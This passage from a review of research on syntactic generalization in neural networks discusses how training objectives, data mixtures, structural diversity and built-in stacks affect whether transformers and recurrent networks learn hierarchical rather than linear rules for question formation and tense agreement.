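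Causal attention alone isn't enough for a network to learn the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues also used it for classification and cloze completion, and those networks failed too. They predicted only one or a few words, never a full sentence.

The classification network may have failed on questions for another reason. It outputs only one auxiliary and so can't do the copying task, which led Ahuja and colleagues to leave the copied sentences out of its training data. The remaining data had no relative clauses on the subject. When they removed the copied sentences from a language model's training data, the model's accuracy on the withheld English questions dropped considerably. Because the classification experiment changed both the objective and the data, it provides little evidence about the effect of the objective alone.

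### The exception on tense

Sequence-to-sequence training came close to language modelling on tense reinflection, an apparent exception to the general pattern. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that the sequence-to-sequence networks used a shortcut, making the verb agree with the first noun. If so, the result is not a real exception, but tense reinflection is also a less useful test, since a language model could use the same shortcut.

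The researchers tested whether language models trained on simple agreement used the shortcut of always agreeing with the first noun. The training data came from grammars they wrote themselves. They gave each network the words before each verb, not just the main verb, and checked whether it preferred the right form every time. In "the walrus that the yaks see sings", "see" has to agree with "yaks", so a network using the shortcut would get that verb wrong. The shortcut would score 33% on this stricter measure, and the language models did substantially better. Running the same check on the tense networks, with both objectives, would show whether the exception is real.

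The tense results also weigh against the idea that language models learn structure from agreement in their input. The input sentences are in the past tense, so predicting them does not train a network on agreement. Yet language modelling did much better on tense than prefix language modelling, which uses the same kind of network. Something else about predicting whole sentences must help, perhaps the need to track where one phrase ends and the next begins.

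### One objective, different rules

Models trained on language modelling can learn different rules even when they differ only in their random seed. The training data also matter. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and transformers on text similar in amount and content to what children hear. The networks became good at predicting this text, but their yes/no questions fitted a linear rule better than the correct hierarchical one. Yedetore and colleagues concluded that, to generalize from text as people do, a learner needs stronger biases than standard networks have.

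This is hard to reconcile with the claim that language modelling itself creates a hierarchical bias, unless the bias is weak enough for the data to override it. Ahuja and colleagues found something similar on simple agreement. Language models trained on only 12 types of sentence showed no preference for either rule, while those trained on 120 types followed the hierarchical one. Since language modelling favors the hierarchical rule on some datasets but not others, it is better described as making that rule more likely than as determining it.

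### Predicting meaning as well as words

Children also have access to the meanings of sentences, which none of these objectives involve. Yedetore and Kim (2024) trained transformers on representations of meaning as well as on word strings. DuSell and Cotterell list training on such representations among the special conditions under which networks have generalized hierarchically.

Meaning might help because it depends on which words belong together. In "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", the negation applies to singing and not to moving. To get this right, a network must connect "doesn't" with "sing", and the same connection would help it leave "doesn't" in place when it forms the question. McCoy and colleagues had suggested that children might use meaning in a similar way.

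However, training a network to produce a meaning is not enough on its own for it to learn the hierarchical rule. Most of Petty and Frank's transformers still made the linear error with "himself" when they translated sentences into logical formulas. Those networks predicted only the formula and not the sentence. The same restriction hurt sequence-to-sequence networks on questions, so it could explain the failure here too.

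Representations of meaning also contain some of the syntactic structure that the network is supposed to learn. A formula such as SEE(ALICE, BOB) shows which noun is the subject and which is the object, much as a parse would. DuSell and Cotterell therefore class such formulas with parse trees as strong syntactic supervision. If a network learns MOVE-MAIN with this help, the result supports the idea that children can use meaning to learn structure, but it does not explain how they would acquire such well-organized meanings.

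## Which properties of the training data favour each rule?

Transformers with the same architecture and objective can learn either rule, and the mix of sentences in their training data strongly affects which one they learn. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2025) varied this mix and kept the network and objective fixed in *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs*, the published version of *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They trained decoder-only transformers as language models for 300,000 steps, with six layers for questions and four for tense. Their main experiments used 50 random seeds per condition, ten times as many as Ahuja and colleagues used.

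They found that center-embedded sentences, which have a clause between the subject and its verb, lead networks towards the hierarchical rule, while right-branching sentences, which have their clauses at the end, do not. In the question-formation task, the networks never turn a center-embedded sentence into a question during training, so the effect there must come from predicting and copying such sentences.

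### Why word pairs fail on center-embedded sentences

Compare these two sentences:

- Right-branching: "my unicorn does chase the dogs that do wait"
- Center-embedded: "my unicorn that the dogs do chase does wait"

In the right-branching sentence, "does" comes straight after "unicorn", so a table of common word pairs is enough to predict a singular auxiliary. "Do" is only one word further from "dogs", so a table of three-word sequences would be enough to predict it.

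In the center-embedded sentence, "does" follows "chase", which has the same form whether the main subject is singular or plural. The previous auxiliary, "do", is misleading because it agrees with "dogs". The relevant noun, "unicorn", is six words back, and would be further back if the relative clause were longer. A table of word sequences would need separate entries for each clause length. Qin and colleagues argue that a tree is a more efficient way to keep track of two subjects and their verbs at once.

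The contrast is a little less sharp in the question data, where the pair "yaks does" in "my walrus by the yaks does read" would mislead a network that relied on word pairs. But a phrase like "by the yaks" adds only three words, so a table of slightly longer word sequences could handle it. Relative clauses are harder to handle this way because they vary more in length and contain their own verbs.

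### Changing the copied sentences

Qin and colleagues changed which sentences the networks copied but kept all the training questions. Every network still reached 100% on ordinary validation questions, but results on the withheld questions varied widely.

| Sentences to copy | Result on the withheld questions |
|---|---|
| None | No network above 75% |
| Right-branching only | No network above 75%, typical score near 25% |
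| 99% right-branching, 1% center-embedded | Consistently 0% |
| 99% center-embedded, 1% right-branching | MOVE-MAIN less likely than in the row below |
| Center-embedded only | Most networks learn MOVE-MAIN |

None of the 50 networks learned MOVE-MAIN when the training data had no center-embedded sentences to copy. They didn't learn MOVE-FIRST either, since their scores were near 25%, which is what guessing would produce.

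These networks had also never processed a sentence with a relative clause on the subject, so the test combined an unfamiliar kind of sentence with an unfamiliar question. The unfamiliar kind of sentence alone might have caused them to fail, whatever rule they had learned for ordinary questions.

Comparing networks trained with 1% and 100% center-embedded sentences among the sentences to copy gives better evidence for the effect of center embedding than removing such sentences completely. Both groups had practised the relevant kind of sentence, and their training sets were the same size. With 1%, or 500 of the 50,000 sentences to copy, the networks had apparently seen enough center-embedded sentences to apply a rule to them, and they applied MOVE-FIRST. When all 50,000 were center-embedded, most networks applied MOVE-MAIN.

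The drop at the other end of the scale, when right-branching sentences replace just 1% of the center-embedded ones, is surprising. All 50,000 training questions already come from right-branching statements, so 500 more hardly change the total. Qin and colleagues report medians here, which may partly explain the drop. If every network scores either 100% or 0%, the median falls from 100% to 0% when the share of successful networks falls from 55% to 45%.

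Center-embedded sentences in the training data make networks more likely to learn the hierarchical rule, but do not guarantee it. In Zhao and colleagues' longer training runs, networks needed far fewer of these sentences than in shorter runs. Average accuracy rose from near 0% to about 80% once they made up 10% of the sentences to copy. But some networks still followed the linear rule, MOVE-FIRST, when all the copied sentences were center-embedded.

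The kind of center embedding a network learns to copy makes little difference to which rule it uses to form questions. The keys are the subject of the relative clause in "the keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table" and its object in "the keys that the bear uses are on the table". Qin and colleagues varied the proportions of the two kinds, with 30 seeds per mixture, and the networks consistently favored MOVE-MAIN on both kinds.

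### Mixtures for tense reinflection

Tense reinflection allows a more direct test because center-embedded sentences can appear in the transformation examples themselves. For example, "The keys that unlock the cabinets are on the table" fits both rules because "keys" and "cabinets" are both plural.

Qin and colleagues dropped the copying task after checking that it made no difference here. They trained networks on mixtures with between 5% and 95% center-embedded sentences. The rest were right-branching sentences, which have a phrase but not a clause between subject and verb, as in "the keys to the cabinets are on the table". They then tested each network separately on both types, using sentences where the two nouns differ in number.

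The networks favored AGREE-SUBJECT on center-embedded sentences regardless of the training mixture, but on right-branching sentences only when a large share of the training data was center-embedded. With few center-embedded examples, the same network tended to make the verb agree with the subject in "the keys that unlock the cabinet" but with the nearest noun in "the keys to the cabinet". A single accuracy figure for both sentence types would hide this split by making it look like a weak preference for one rule.

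The improvement on right-branching sentences is more interesting because the added training examples were center-embedded. Qin and colleagues conclude that training on embedded sentences teaches networks to treat simple ones as hierarchical. The shortcut described earlier, agreement with the first noun, could also explain this result, because the subject still comes first. The experiment shows that center-embedded sentences lead networks away from AGREE-RECENT, but not that the networks always adopt AGREE-SUBJECT instead.

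A network could also handle some center-embedded sentences by a different shortcut, giving the main verb the same number as the verb before it. This works for "the keys that unlock the cabinet are", where both verbs agree with "keys", but fails on "the keys that the bear uses are". When 99% of the training sentences were center-embedded, training on the first kind did produce higher accuracy than training on the second. But networks trained mostly on the second kind, where this shortcut is unreliable, also clearly preferred the hierarchical answer, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation.

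### Why do identical designs learn different rules?

Researchers had seen large differences between seeds before these experiments. In 2020, McCoy and colleagues found that first-word accuracy in one design, the SRN with content-based attention, ranged from 17% to 90% across its 100 copies. The median of 64% suggested a mild preference for MOVE-MAIN, but some copies mostly followed MOVE-FIRST and others MOVE-MAIN.

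This variation could come from the starting weights or the order of the examples. Qin and colleagues also varied both together. They cite Dodge and colleagues, who found that the two contributed about equally in other language tasks.

Qin and colleagues asked whether networks that end with different accuracies also behave differently during training. They measured accuracy on the generalization set every 2,000 steps and calculated the total variation, the average size of the change from one measurement to the next:

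TV = (1 / |*T*|) Σ<sub>t ∈ T</sub> |Acc<sub>t</sub> − Acc<sub>t−1</sub>|

where Acc<sub>t</sub> is the accuracy at measurement *t* and |*T*| is the number of changes in the sum.

An invented network has successive accuracies of 0%, 60%, 20%, 80% and 100%. The changes are 60, 40, 60 and 20 percentage points, so the total variation is 180 / 4 = 45 points. A second invented network that rises steadily through 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% has a total variation of 25 points. Both end at 100%, but the first has a higher total variation because its accuracy fell from 60% to 20% along the way.

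A full run has about 150 measurements, so a network that climbs from 0% to 100% without falling back has a total variation of only about 0.7 points. A network with low total variation may therefore have changed its rule, but it didn't keep switching back and forth.

For questions, Qin and colleagues found that every stable run reached a final accuracy near 0% or near 100%, regardless of the mixture of copied sentences in the training data. The runs that ended in between were those whose accuracy had fluctuated during training. A plot of total variation against final accuracy is shaped like a horseshoe, with the stable runs at its two ends. The tense results on right-branching sentences have a similar shape.

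Mixed data produced more unstable runs than data dominated by one type of sentence. With 10% right-branching sentences, some stable runs settled on MOVE-MAIN and others on MOVE-FIRST. So the mixture affects both how likely a run is to be stable and which rule it settles on.

The lack of stable runs at intermediate accuracies is a real finding, since a network that rose to 60% and stayed there would have very low total variation and so count as stable. The size of the swings is harder to interpret because first-word accuracy counts a near-tie between two auxiliaries as a full preference. A tiny change in the weights that tips many near-ties at once can swing accuracy from one extreme to the other while barely changing the probabilities. Calculating total variation from the probabilities would show how much of the instability comes from near-ties.

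The two clusters are also clear only after Qin and colleagues exclude the unstable runs. Zhao and colleagues kept all their runs and still found clusters near 0% and 100%, which makes it less likely that the exclusion created the pattern. Their longer training may have given more networks time to settle. (Whether two clusters mean that a network has either one rule or the other is a separate matter.)

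### How many sentence structures are enough?

The number of different syntactic structures in the training data also affects which rule a model learns. "My unicorn entertains her tyrannosaurus" and "your zebra eats some apples" have the same syntax tree but no words in common. Qin and colleagues define the diversity of a dataset as the number of distinct syntax trees in it, so a dataset of 50,000 different sentences can have a diversity of 1.

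They trained networks on 50,000 ordinary questions and 50,000 center-embedded sentences to copy, varying only the number of distinct syntax trees among the copied sentences. At each level of diversity, they measured total variation and counted the runs they considered committed to a rule, meaning those that ended above 95% or below 5%.

| Distinct trees among the varied sentences | Typical result |
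|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training, but no general rule |
| About 5 to 20 | Unstable training, with different outcomes for different seeds |
| 50 or more | Stable training, with most runs committed to a rule |

The boundaries are approximate. The surprising part is the middle row, since adding variety to very uniform data at first makes training less stable.

Qin and colleagues call the first row the memorization regime. To see what the networks had memorized, they compared the trees of the withheld questions with those of the copied sentences using tree-edit distance, the smallest number of node additions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into another. Networks that had copied only one type of center-embedded tree applied MOVE-MAIN to withheld questions with the same tree or a similar one. As the distance grew, accuracy fell to about 25%, the level expected from guessing.

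"Memorization" is a slightly odd name for this, because the networks had copied sentences with that tree but had never turned one into a question, so they had no stored answers to recall. What they had learned transferred from copying to questions, but only for structures close to the one they knew. With five trees, accuracy no longer depended on distance, so even this small amount of variety let the networks apply the rule more widely.

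Data that favor the linear rule produce the same three regimes. Qin and colleagues made 99% of the sentences to copy right-branching and 1% center-embedded, then varied the number of distinct syntax trees among the center-embedded sentences. With few trees, training was stable but the networks followed no general rule. With an intermediate number, training was unstable, and with many, most networks settled on MOVE-FIRST.

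Variety among the 500 center-embedded sentences in a training set of 100,000 examples helped networks commit to the linear rule. A few varied center-embedded sentences seem to teach the network to apply whatever rule it has to sentences with complex subjects, but it takes many more to make that rule hierarchical.

Diversity also matters in other tasks. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) increased the variety of structures in SLOG, a test of how well networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. Average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 47.7%, mostly because the noun phrases were more varied. Other changes to the data, such as to the order of the output, sometimes had large effects too. According to the paper, a simple count of types misses much of what makes natural language varied. For example, agreement between subject and verb becomes relevant only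 when the data contain both plural nouns and verbs in different tenses.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a diversity threshold, for a task that doesn't involve syntax, above which a transformer should settle on a general method and never go on to memorize its training tasks. The paper estimates this threshold partly by extrapolation, so it is still a hypothesis. The thresholds for syntax trees come from a small artificial grammar and one size of network, so they need not be similar to this one.

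### Does competition explain structural grokking?

Qin and colleagues argue that the late rise in accuracy found by Murty and colleagues comes from competition between parts of the training data. Right-branching sentences favour the linear rule, centre-embedded sentences favour the hierarchical rule, and the original question data contain both. A network first learns the simpler word patterns, then shifts to the hierarchical rule as it learns to predict centre-embedded sentences. Qin and colleagues say that a network trained without competing subsets learns one rule or the other immediately.

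This explanation has some support. It accounts for why seeds matter so much on mixed data and why training is more stable when one type of sentence dominates. It also fits Ahuja and colleagues' finding that the delay nearly disappeared when they added questions consistent only with MOVE-MAIN, since those examples give the hierarchical rule a clear advantage.

But total variation measures how much accuracy changes, not when it rises. A network could switch smoothly from MOVE-FIRST to MOVE-MAIN late in training and still count as stable. To show that competition causes the delay, one would need to check that accuracy rises earlier in mixtures with fewer competing sentences.

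The question experiments also never completely remove competition from right-branching sentences. Even when all the copied sentences are center-embedded, the 50,000 training questions and the statements they come from are right-branching. This could explain why some of Zhao and colleagues' networks still learned MOVE-FIRST in that condition. The researchers suggest another reason, that even their most favorable data may not have been diverse enough.

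In the diversity experiments, training was unstable at intermediate diversity even when every copied sentence was center-embedded. Qin and colleagues attribute this to another kind of competition, between memorized patterns and a general rule, and use it to link structural grokking with classic grokking. The link is plausible, but the explanation becomes hard to disprove if every unstable run counts as evidence of some competition. A way to identify what is competing inside the network would strengthen it, so Ahuja and colleagues' evidence for coexisting subnetworks is relevant here.

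Classic grokking provides a partial parallel. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) trained networks in ten settings with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the time to grok was typically 8% of the mean, but it reached 18% in a setting near the boundary where networks only just grok before training ends. This matches the idea that chance matters most between two regimes, although it is only one setting, and the variation is in when networks generalize rather than which rule they learn.

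Murty and colleagues also saw generalization accuracy rise late in training on strings of nested brackets, which have no right-branching and center-embedded sentences to compete. Short-range and long-range bracket pairs may compete in a similar way, but Qin and colleagues tested only English questions and tense.

### Wexler, Lightfoot and the depth of embedding

Linguists have long asked how complex the sentences a child hears must be for the child to learn grammar, and they measure this complexity in degrees. Qin and colleagues connect their results to two answers. Kenneth Wexler argued in 1980 that all the syntactic rules of English are learnable from "degree 2" data. David Lightfoot argued in 1989 that children can learn a particular rule from simpler data if they also get rich evidence from outside that rule.

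Qin and colleagues treat right-branching sentences as degree 1 and center-embedded ones as degree 2. Networks trained without center-embedded sentences failed to prefer the hierarchical rule. They take this as confirmation that degree 1 data alone can't produce that preference, at least without a stronger bias in the architecture. They also see support for Lightfoot, because their networks learned to form complex questions with the help of complex statements, without being trained on any complex questions.

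The link to Wexler is weak. Lightfoot's paper defends "degree-0 learnability". If a sentence with no embedded clause has degree 0, then "my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" and "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move" both have degree 1, because each has one embedded clause. The position of that clause differs between the sentences but its depth is the same, so the experiment didn't compare the degrees in Wexler's argument.

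Wexler's claim is also about what data is enough for a human learner. A transformer's failure on simpler data can't confirm that claim, since a child may have biases that the transformer lacks. Qin and colleagues concede much of this point by including a condition about architecture.

The link to Lightfoot is stronger but still partial. The networks used evidence from one task to choose a rule in another, which is the kind of help Lightfoot's argument requires. But the helpful sentences contained embedded clauses, so the result doesn't show that a learner could manage with simple sentences alone. It does weaken a version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument in which a child needs to hear complex questions to learn MOVE-MAIN from the input, because complex statements, which may be more common, could provide some of the same evidence.

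### What ambiguous data still reveal

Every question in these training sets fits both MOVE-MAIN and MOVE-FIRST, but the copied statements contain indirect evidence about syntax. They show where clauses can go and, in the question data, which auxiliaries agree with which nouns. A language model has to predict these statements too, so when it learns MOVE-MAIN, the preference may come partly from this evidence and not from the network alone.

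In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in ordinary text. They trained five transformers on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on 15 grammatical phenomena, including agreement across a relative clause. Each test pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the network passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

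To find the training sentences that matter for a phenomenon, they used influence functions, which estimate the effect of leaving out sentence *i* without retraining the network:

f(θ̂<sub>−i</sub>) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1 / *N*) q<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> g<sub>i</sub>

Here *f* measures the network's errors on the grammatical pairs, θ̂ is its trained weights, θ̂<sub>−i</sub> is the weights it would have if trained without sentence *i*, and *N* is the number of training sentences. The vector g<sub>i</sub> describes how the loss on sentence *i* changes with each weight, q does the same for *f*, and H describes the curvature of the overall training loss. A sentence gets a high score when changing the weights to predict it better would also reduce the errors on the grammatical pairs. The exact calculation takes too much computation for a large network, so Dai and colleagues approximated it and adjusted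 the scores so that a few sentences with large gradients would not dominate.

For each phenomenon, they filtered out the sentences that contain it directly and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. Then they retrained the networks from scratch without those sentences. This reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency did, for every phenomenon and in all five networks. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

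The influential sentences mattered for more than their vocabulary, since removing 60,000 sentences with words similar to those in the test did less damage than removing the influential ones. For the median phenomenon, the influential sentences also met some of the structural conditions 4.7 times as often as the random ones. Center-embedded statements could provide this sort of evidence for questions.

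Any direct example the filters missed would count as indirect evidence, which limits what the experiment can show. The largest losses also came mostly from phenomena that the original networks had barely learned. Still, retraining gives stronger evidence than influence scores alone, which are only estimates.

Small changes to ordinary text can also have large effects. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) replaced 1% of a network's web training text with artificial sentences that target a particular grammatical pattern. Accuracy rose from 20.9% to 69.4% on a test of whether "only" is in the right structural position for a later word like "ever". Random artificial sentences lowered it to 17.0%. Sentences aimed at a different pattern, involving "there", raised it to 45.4%. That is still below the 50% expected from guessing, so these sentences may have weakened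 a wrong preference without teaching the right one.

*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* comes close to testing what happens when the indirect evidence is removed too. Its ambiguous corpora leave out sentences with a noun between subject and verb and sentences with deeply embedded clauses. Small transformers trained on two such corpora in succession scored between 51% and 56% on artificial English agreement tests, where guessing gives 50%. When the first corpus was English and included the missing sentences, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 61.5%, although the second corpus was still ambiguous.

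The benefit was smaller when the first corpus was in another language, at 1.7 points for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. It also depended on shared vocabulary. When the researchers gave every English word a new code in the second corpus, the benefit of the earlier English evidence fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. When the two corpora shared 1,000 codes, it recovered to 5.8. The networks' knowledge of structure therefore seems to have been tied to particular words, at least when the transformer's layers stayed frozen in the second stage of training.

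The low scores on ambiguous text fit the idea that earlier successes relied on indirect evidence, but they aren't conclusive. Even the networks trained with helpful sentences reached only 61.5%, so the small training sets may have lowered every network's score. Each stage used only 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The parser may also have missed some sentences that should have been removed. An artificial grammar avoids the parsing problem, but removing every center-embedded sentence from its training data also leaves the network unprepared for the test sentences, as Qin and colleagues' first ablation shows.

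## Can a network with a built-in stack learn the hierarchical rule without parse trees?

A stack is a list that changes only at one end, called the top. Pushing adds an item to the top and popping removes the top item, so the last item added is the first removed. Nested clauses follow the same order, since a relative clause that begins inside a main clause has to end before the main clause can continue. Many parsers use stacks for this reason.

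Here is how a stack could handle "the salamanders who do sleep don't amuse my newt", an example from DuSell and Cotterell.

| Words read | Action | Stack afterwards, top item first |
|---|---|---|
| the salamanders | Push "main clause" | main clause |
| who | Push "relative clause" | relative clause, main clause |
| do | None | relative clause, main clause |
| sleep | Pop | main clause |
| don't | None | main clause |
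| amuse my newt | Pop | (empty) |

The relative clause is on top of the stack when "do" arrives, and the main clause is on top when "don't" arrives. MOVE-MAIN then means moving to the front the auxiliary that arrives while the main clause is on top. This works however many clauses the subject contains, because each one adds a push and a matching pop. A stack item can also record, for example, that "salamanders" is plural, which would help with agreement.

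Adding a stack might make the hierarchical rule easier to learn, but the network could still learn the linear rule, MOVE-FIRST. A transformer doesn't need a stack to represent sentences with a few levels of nesting. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) shows how to construct ordinary transformers for grammars of limited depth, with the number of layers growing in proportion to that depth.

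### Stacks that a network can learn to use

An ordinary stack either pushes an item or doesn't. Training adjusts a network's weights slightly, according to how each change affects the error, and a slight change usually has no effect on an all-or-nothing choice. A differentiable stack replaces that choice with a blend of the options, so the network can learn from its errors on words when to push and pop, without a parse tree.

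The simpler of the two kinds that DuSell and Cotterell used is the superposition stack, which Joulin and Mikolov proposed in 2015. The network gives a probability to each of three actions: push, pop and no action. The stack then averages the three possible results, position by position:

V<sub>t</sub>[i] = a<sub>push</sub> V<sub>t−1</sub>[i−1] + a<sub>none</sub> V<sub>t−1</sub>[i] + a<sub>pop</sub> V<sub>t−1</sub>[i+1]

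Here V<sub>t</sub>[i] is the *i*th vector from the top after word *t*, and V<sub>t−1</sub>[0] stands for the new vector to push. Suppose each vector is a single number, the top two items are 0.2 and 0.6, and the new item is 0.9. If the probabilities are 0.7 for push, 0.2 for no action and 0.1 for pop, the new top item is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.73. The network reads only this top item.

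Blending causes trouble when a sentence has more than one possible structure. After "the salamanders who do read", the relative clause may be over, or "the newspaper" may follow. A superposition stack can give half its weight to a pop, but at the next word the network applies the same action probabilities to both possibilities.

The nondeterministic stack keeps the possibilities apart. It simulates a pushdown automaton, a simple machine with a stack and a few internal states, and the weight of each action can depend on the current state and the symbol on top of the stack. A run π is one possible sequence of actions, which corresponds to one way of parsing the sentence so far. Its weight ψ(π) is the product of the weights of its actions, and v(π) is the vector on top of the stack when it ends. For each state *s* and top symbol *x*, the network receives

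r<sub>t</sub>[s, x] = Σ<sub>π ending in s with x on top</sub> ψ(π) v(π) / Σ<sub>all π</sub> ψ(π)

so a parse with more weight has more influence on the result. The number of runs grows exponentially with the length of the sentence, but an algorithm that shares work between runs can compute the sums in time that grows with the cube of the length. DuSell and Cotterell used three states and three symbols, which gives 189 action weights for every word, compared with three for the superposition stack.

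*Stack Attention* (DuSell and Chiang, 2023) tested transformers with a superposition stack and with a nondeterministic stack on strings followed by their own mirror image, such as 011110. A network should push during the first half and pop during the second, but nothing marks the middle. Transformers with the nondeterministic stack did well, while ordinary transformers and those with the superposition stack did poorly. The nondeterministic stack also slightly improved the prediction of English text, but had no consistent benefit in a small translation experiment.

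In these transformers, the stack takes the place of ordinary attention in one layer. Each word's vector determines the action weights and the vector to push, and the stack's output is then added back to the word's vector. (The similarly named *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) instead puts attention weights on earlier words, to show where the top of the stack is.)

DuSell and Cotterell put the stack in the third layer of their five-layer transformers. They also built versions with two stacks, in the second and fourth layers, because a stack returns items in reverse order, whereas a question repeats most of the statement's words in their original order. They reasoned that the first stack could parse the statement, the attention layer between them could copy it, and the second stack could handle the structure of the question.

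### A partial success on questions

DuSell and Cotterell compared these designs on English questions, German questions, English passives and tense reinflection with "do". They gave every network about 200,000 weights, so the networks with stacks were no larger than those without. Like the language models of Ahuja and colleagues, all the networks learned to predict both the input statement and the output. DuSell and Cotterell trained five copies of each design and stopped training when results on validation examples no longer improved.

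All the transformers mastered ordinary English questions. The table gives the average probability of each kind of output on the withheld ones.

| Stack in the transformer | MOVE-MAIN first word | Full MOVE-MAIN question | Full MOVE-FIRST question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| One superposition | 32.5% | 3.9% | 20.2% |
| Two superposition | 69.7% | 16.1% | 22.2% |
| One nondeterministic | 73.2% | 31.8% | 1.8% |
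| Two nondeterministic | 86.2% | 19.1% | 6.7% |

Without a stack, the first-word and whole-question measures favored different rules. With one nondeterministic stack, both measures favored the hierarchical rule, and the network would produce the fully correct question 32% of the time on average. The standard deviation across the five copies was 19 percentage points, so it's unclear whether one stack is better than two. The improvement over 0.5% is too large for that variation to explain, though.

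Adding a stack wasn't enough by itself. Both designs with superposition stacks still gave the complete question formed by the linear rule more probability than the one formed by the hierarchical rule, and with a single superposition stack, even the first word usually followed MOVE-FIRST. This suggests that keeping several parses apart is what helped.

However, the scores don't show that the successful networks used their stacks to parse. In *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, Hao, Merrill and colleagues found that recurrent networks with stacks can learn sensible ways to use them, but that more complex networks often learn approximate solutions. Because it is often hard to interpret what a differentiable stack is doing, Merrill, Khazan and colleagues tried to recover syntax trees from the timing of such networks' pushes in *Finding Hierarchical Structure in Neural Stacks Using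 Unsupervised Parsing*. The same analysis of the question-forming transformers could show whether they push at the start of a relative clause and pop at its end.

The choice of training algorithm also mattered. DuSell and Cotterell report that AdamW, a common variant of the algorithm they used, generally led to weaker hierarchical generalization, so the preference for the hierarchical rule doesn't come from the stack alone.

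### The other tasks

On German questions, the transformer with one nondeterministic stack gave nearly all its probability to the right first word, but only 0.4% to the complete question. On passives, it gave 61% to the right noun and 38% to the noun predicted by the linear rule, while the ordinary transformer gave them 53% and 20%. The stack therefore didn't clearly help with passives, and no design produced complete passives of the kind withheld from training.

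On tense reinflection with "do", the same stack raised the probability of the correct sentence from 14.5% to 41.6%, but the linear answer was still more probable, at 52.1%. On McCoy and colleagues' original tense data, without "do", the stack did not help. The correct sentence had a probability of 5.6% with the stack, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary transformer.

DuSell and Cotterell cite an argument by Mulligan and colleagues that tense reinflection is an unnatural task, because speakers don't usually form the present tense by starting from the past. This is a reason to doubt that the task resembles what children do, but it doesn't explain why these networks tend to follow AGREE-RECENT, since a network trained from scratch starts with no information about which tense is basic.

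DuSell and Cotterell also tested a version of English questions with the auxiliary "have". The transformer with one nondeterministic stack was about evenly split, with 14.0% for the complete hierarchical question and 12.9% for the linear one. With two stacks, the figures were 19.0% and 0.6%. So the preference for MOVE-MAIN carries over to similar data, but the best number of stacks differs.

### Is it the first network to generalize like people?

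DuSell and Cotterell claim to be the first to show neural networks that generalize as humans do without syntactic information, pretraining on very large amounts of text, or training long after validation results have levelled off.

The last condition is essential to the claim because, with long training, ordinary transformers had already succeeded without a stack or parses. The overtrained language models of Murty and colleagues and of Ahuja and colleagues came to prefer the hierarchical rule on both questions and tense, whereas none of the transformers with stacks got above about 10% main-verb accuracy on the original tense data.

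It is reasonable to treat long training as a special condition, because the overtrained networks followed MOVE-FIRST for thousands of steps before they changed, whereas Crain and Nakayama's children, some only three years old, never made the linear error. A network that reaches the hierarchical rule by the time it has learned ordinary questions fits the evidence from children better. It would still be worth training the transformers with stacks for 300,000 steps to see whether they go on to master both tasks.

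Earlier models had partly succeeded even without long training. McCoy and colleagues' GRU with location-based attention put the right auxiliary first 78% of the time, more often than the transformer with one nondeterministic stack, but it hardly ever got the rest of the question right. DuSell and Cotterell mention that a GRU Mulligan and colleagues trained on several tasks at once got 10% of the complete questions right. The new result is mainly the rise in correct complete questions to 32%.

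The evidence supports the claim that a nondeterministic stack makes a small transformer more likely to form questions by the hierarchical rule, without parses or prolonged training. It doesn't show that the network generalizes like people. The network assigned about two thirds of the probability to questions that neither rule produces. Children also make many mistakes on these questions, but they handle agreement in the present tense, where the network still favored the linear rule. DuSell and Cotterell acknowledge that their results don't extend to tense and that they haven't found one architecture that generalizes hierarchically on both tasks.

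### Why the recurrent networks failed

DuSell and Cotterell also added stacks to SRNs and LSTMs, but none of these networks learned to form ordinary English questions. Without a stack, the SRN gave the correct output an average probability of 46.5% and the LSTM 0.3%. With stacks, no recurrent network got above 12%, which is too low to reveal a preference between the rules.

The networks most likely failed because they had no attention, so they had to keep the whole statement in memory and then repeat it. A stack is poorly suited to this because it returns the last word first.

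McCoy and colleagues' LSTM without attention got 94% of ordinary questions right, so lack of attention can't be the whole explanation. Their LSTM had a separate encoder and decoder and learned to predict only the output. The new networks had to predict the statement too, and the limit of 200,000 weights may have left them too small to do both.

The usual connection between a stack and a recurrent network also causes a delay, because the network acts on the stack after reading one word but gets the result only with the next. DuSell and Cotterell added a direct connection from the stack to the prediction. This raised the score of the LSTM with a nondeterministic stack on ordinary questions, but only from 0.2% to 11.8%.

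Passives were easier, and the SRN without a stack assigned correct ordinary passives a probability of 92.6%, so its behavior on withheld passives is more informative. There it assigned 6% to the hierarchical rule's noun and 15% to the linear rule's noun, showing little preference for either.

### Other ways to build in structure

The Tree Transformer, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, restricts attention instead of adding a memory. In each layer, it estimates a probability a<sub>k</sub> that word *k* and the next word belong to the same phrase. The probability that words *i* and *j* belong together is the product of the links between them,

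C<sub>i,j</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> × a<sub>i+1</sub> × … × a<sub>j−1</sub>

and the network multiplies its ordinary attention weights by these probabilities. The links can only get stronger from one layer to the next, so small phrases should merge into larger ones, as in a syntax tree.

In *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, Ginn trained a large Tree Transformer on 51 million tokens of English and found little sign of such trees. The link probabilities were close to 50% in the first layer, 75% in the second and 87.5% in the third, regardless of the words. From the fourth layer on, the network was practically an ordinary transformer. The small remaining differences between the probabilities did group "the" with "dogs" before "run", but they kept a relative clause together as a phrase in only about 5% of the test sentences.

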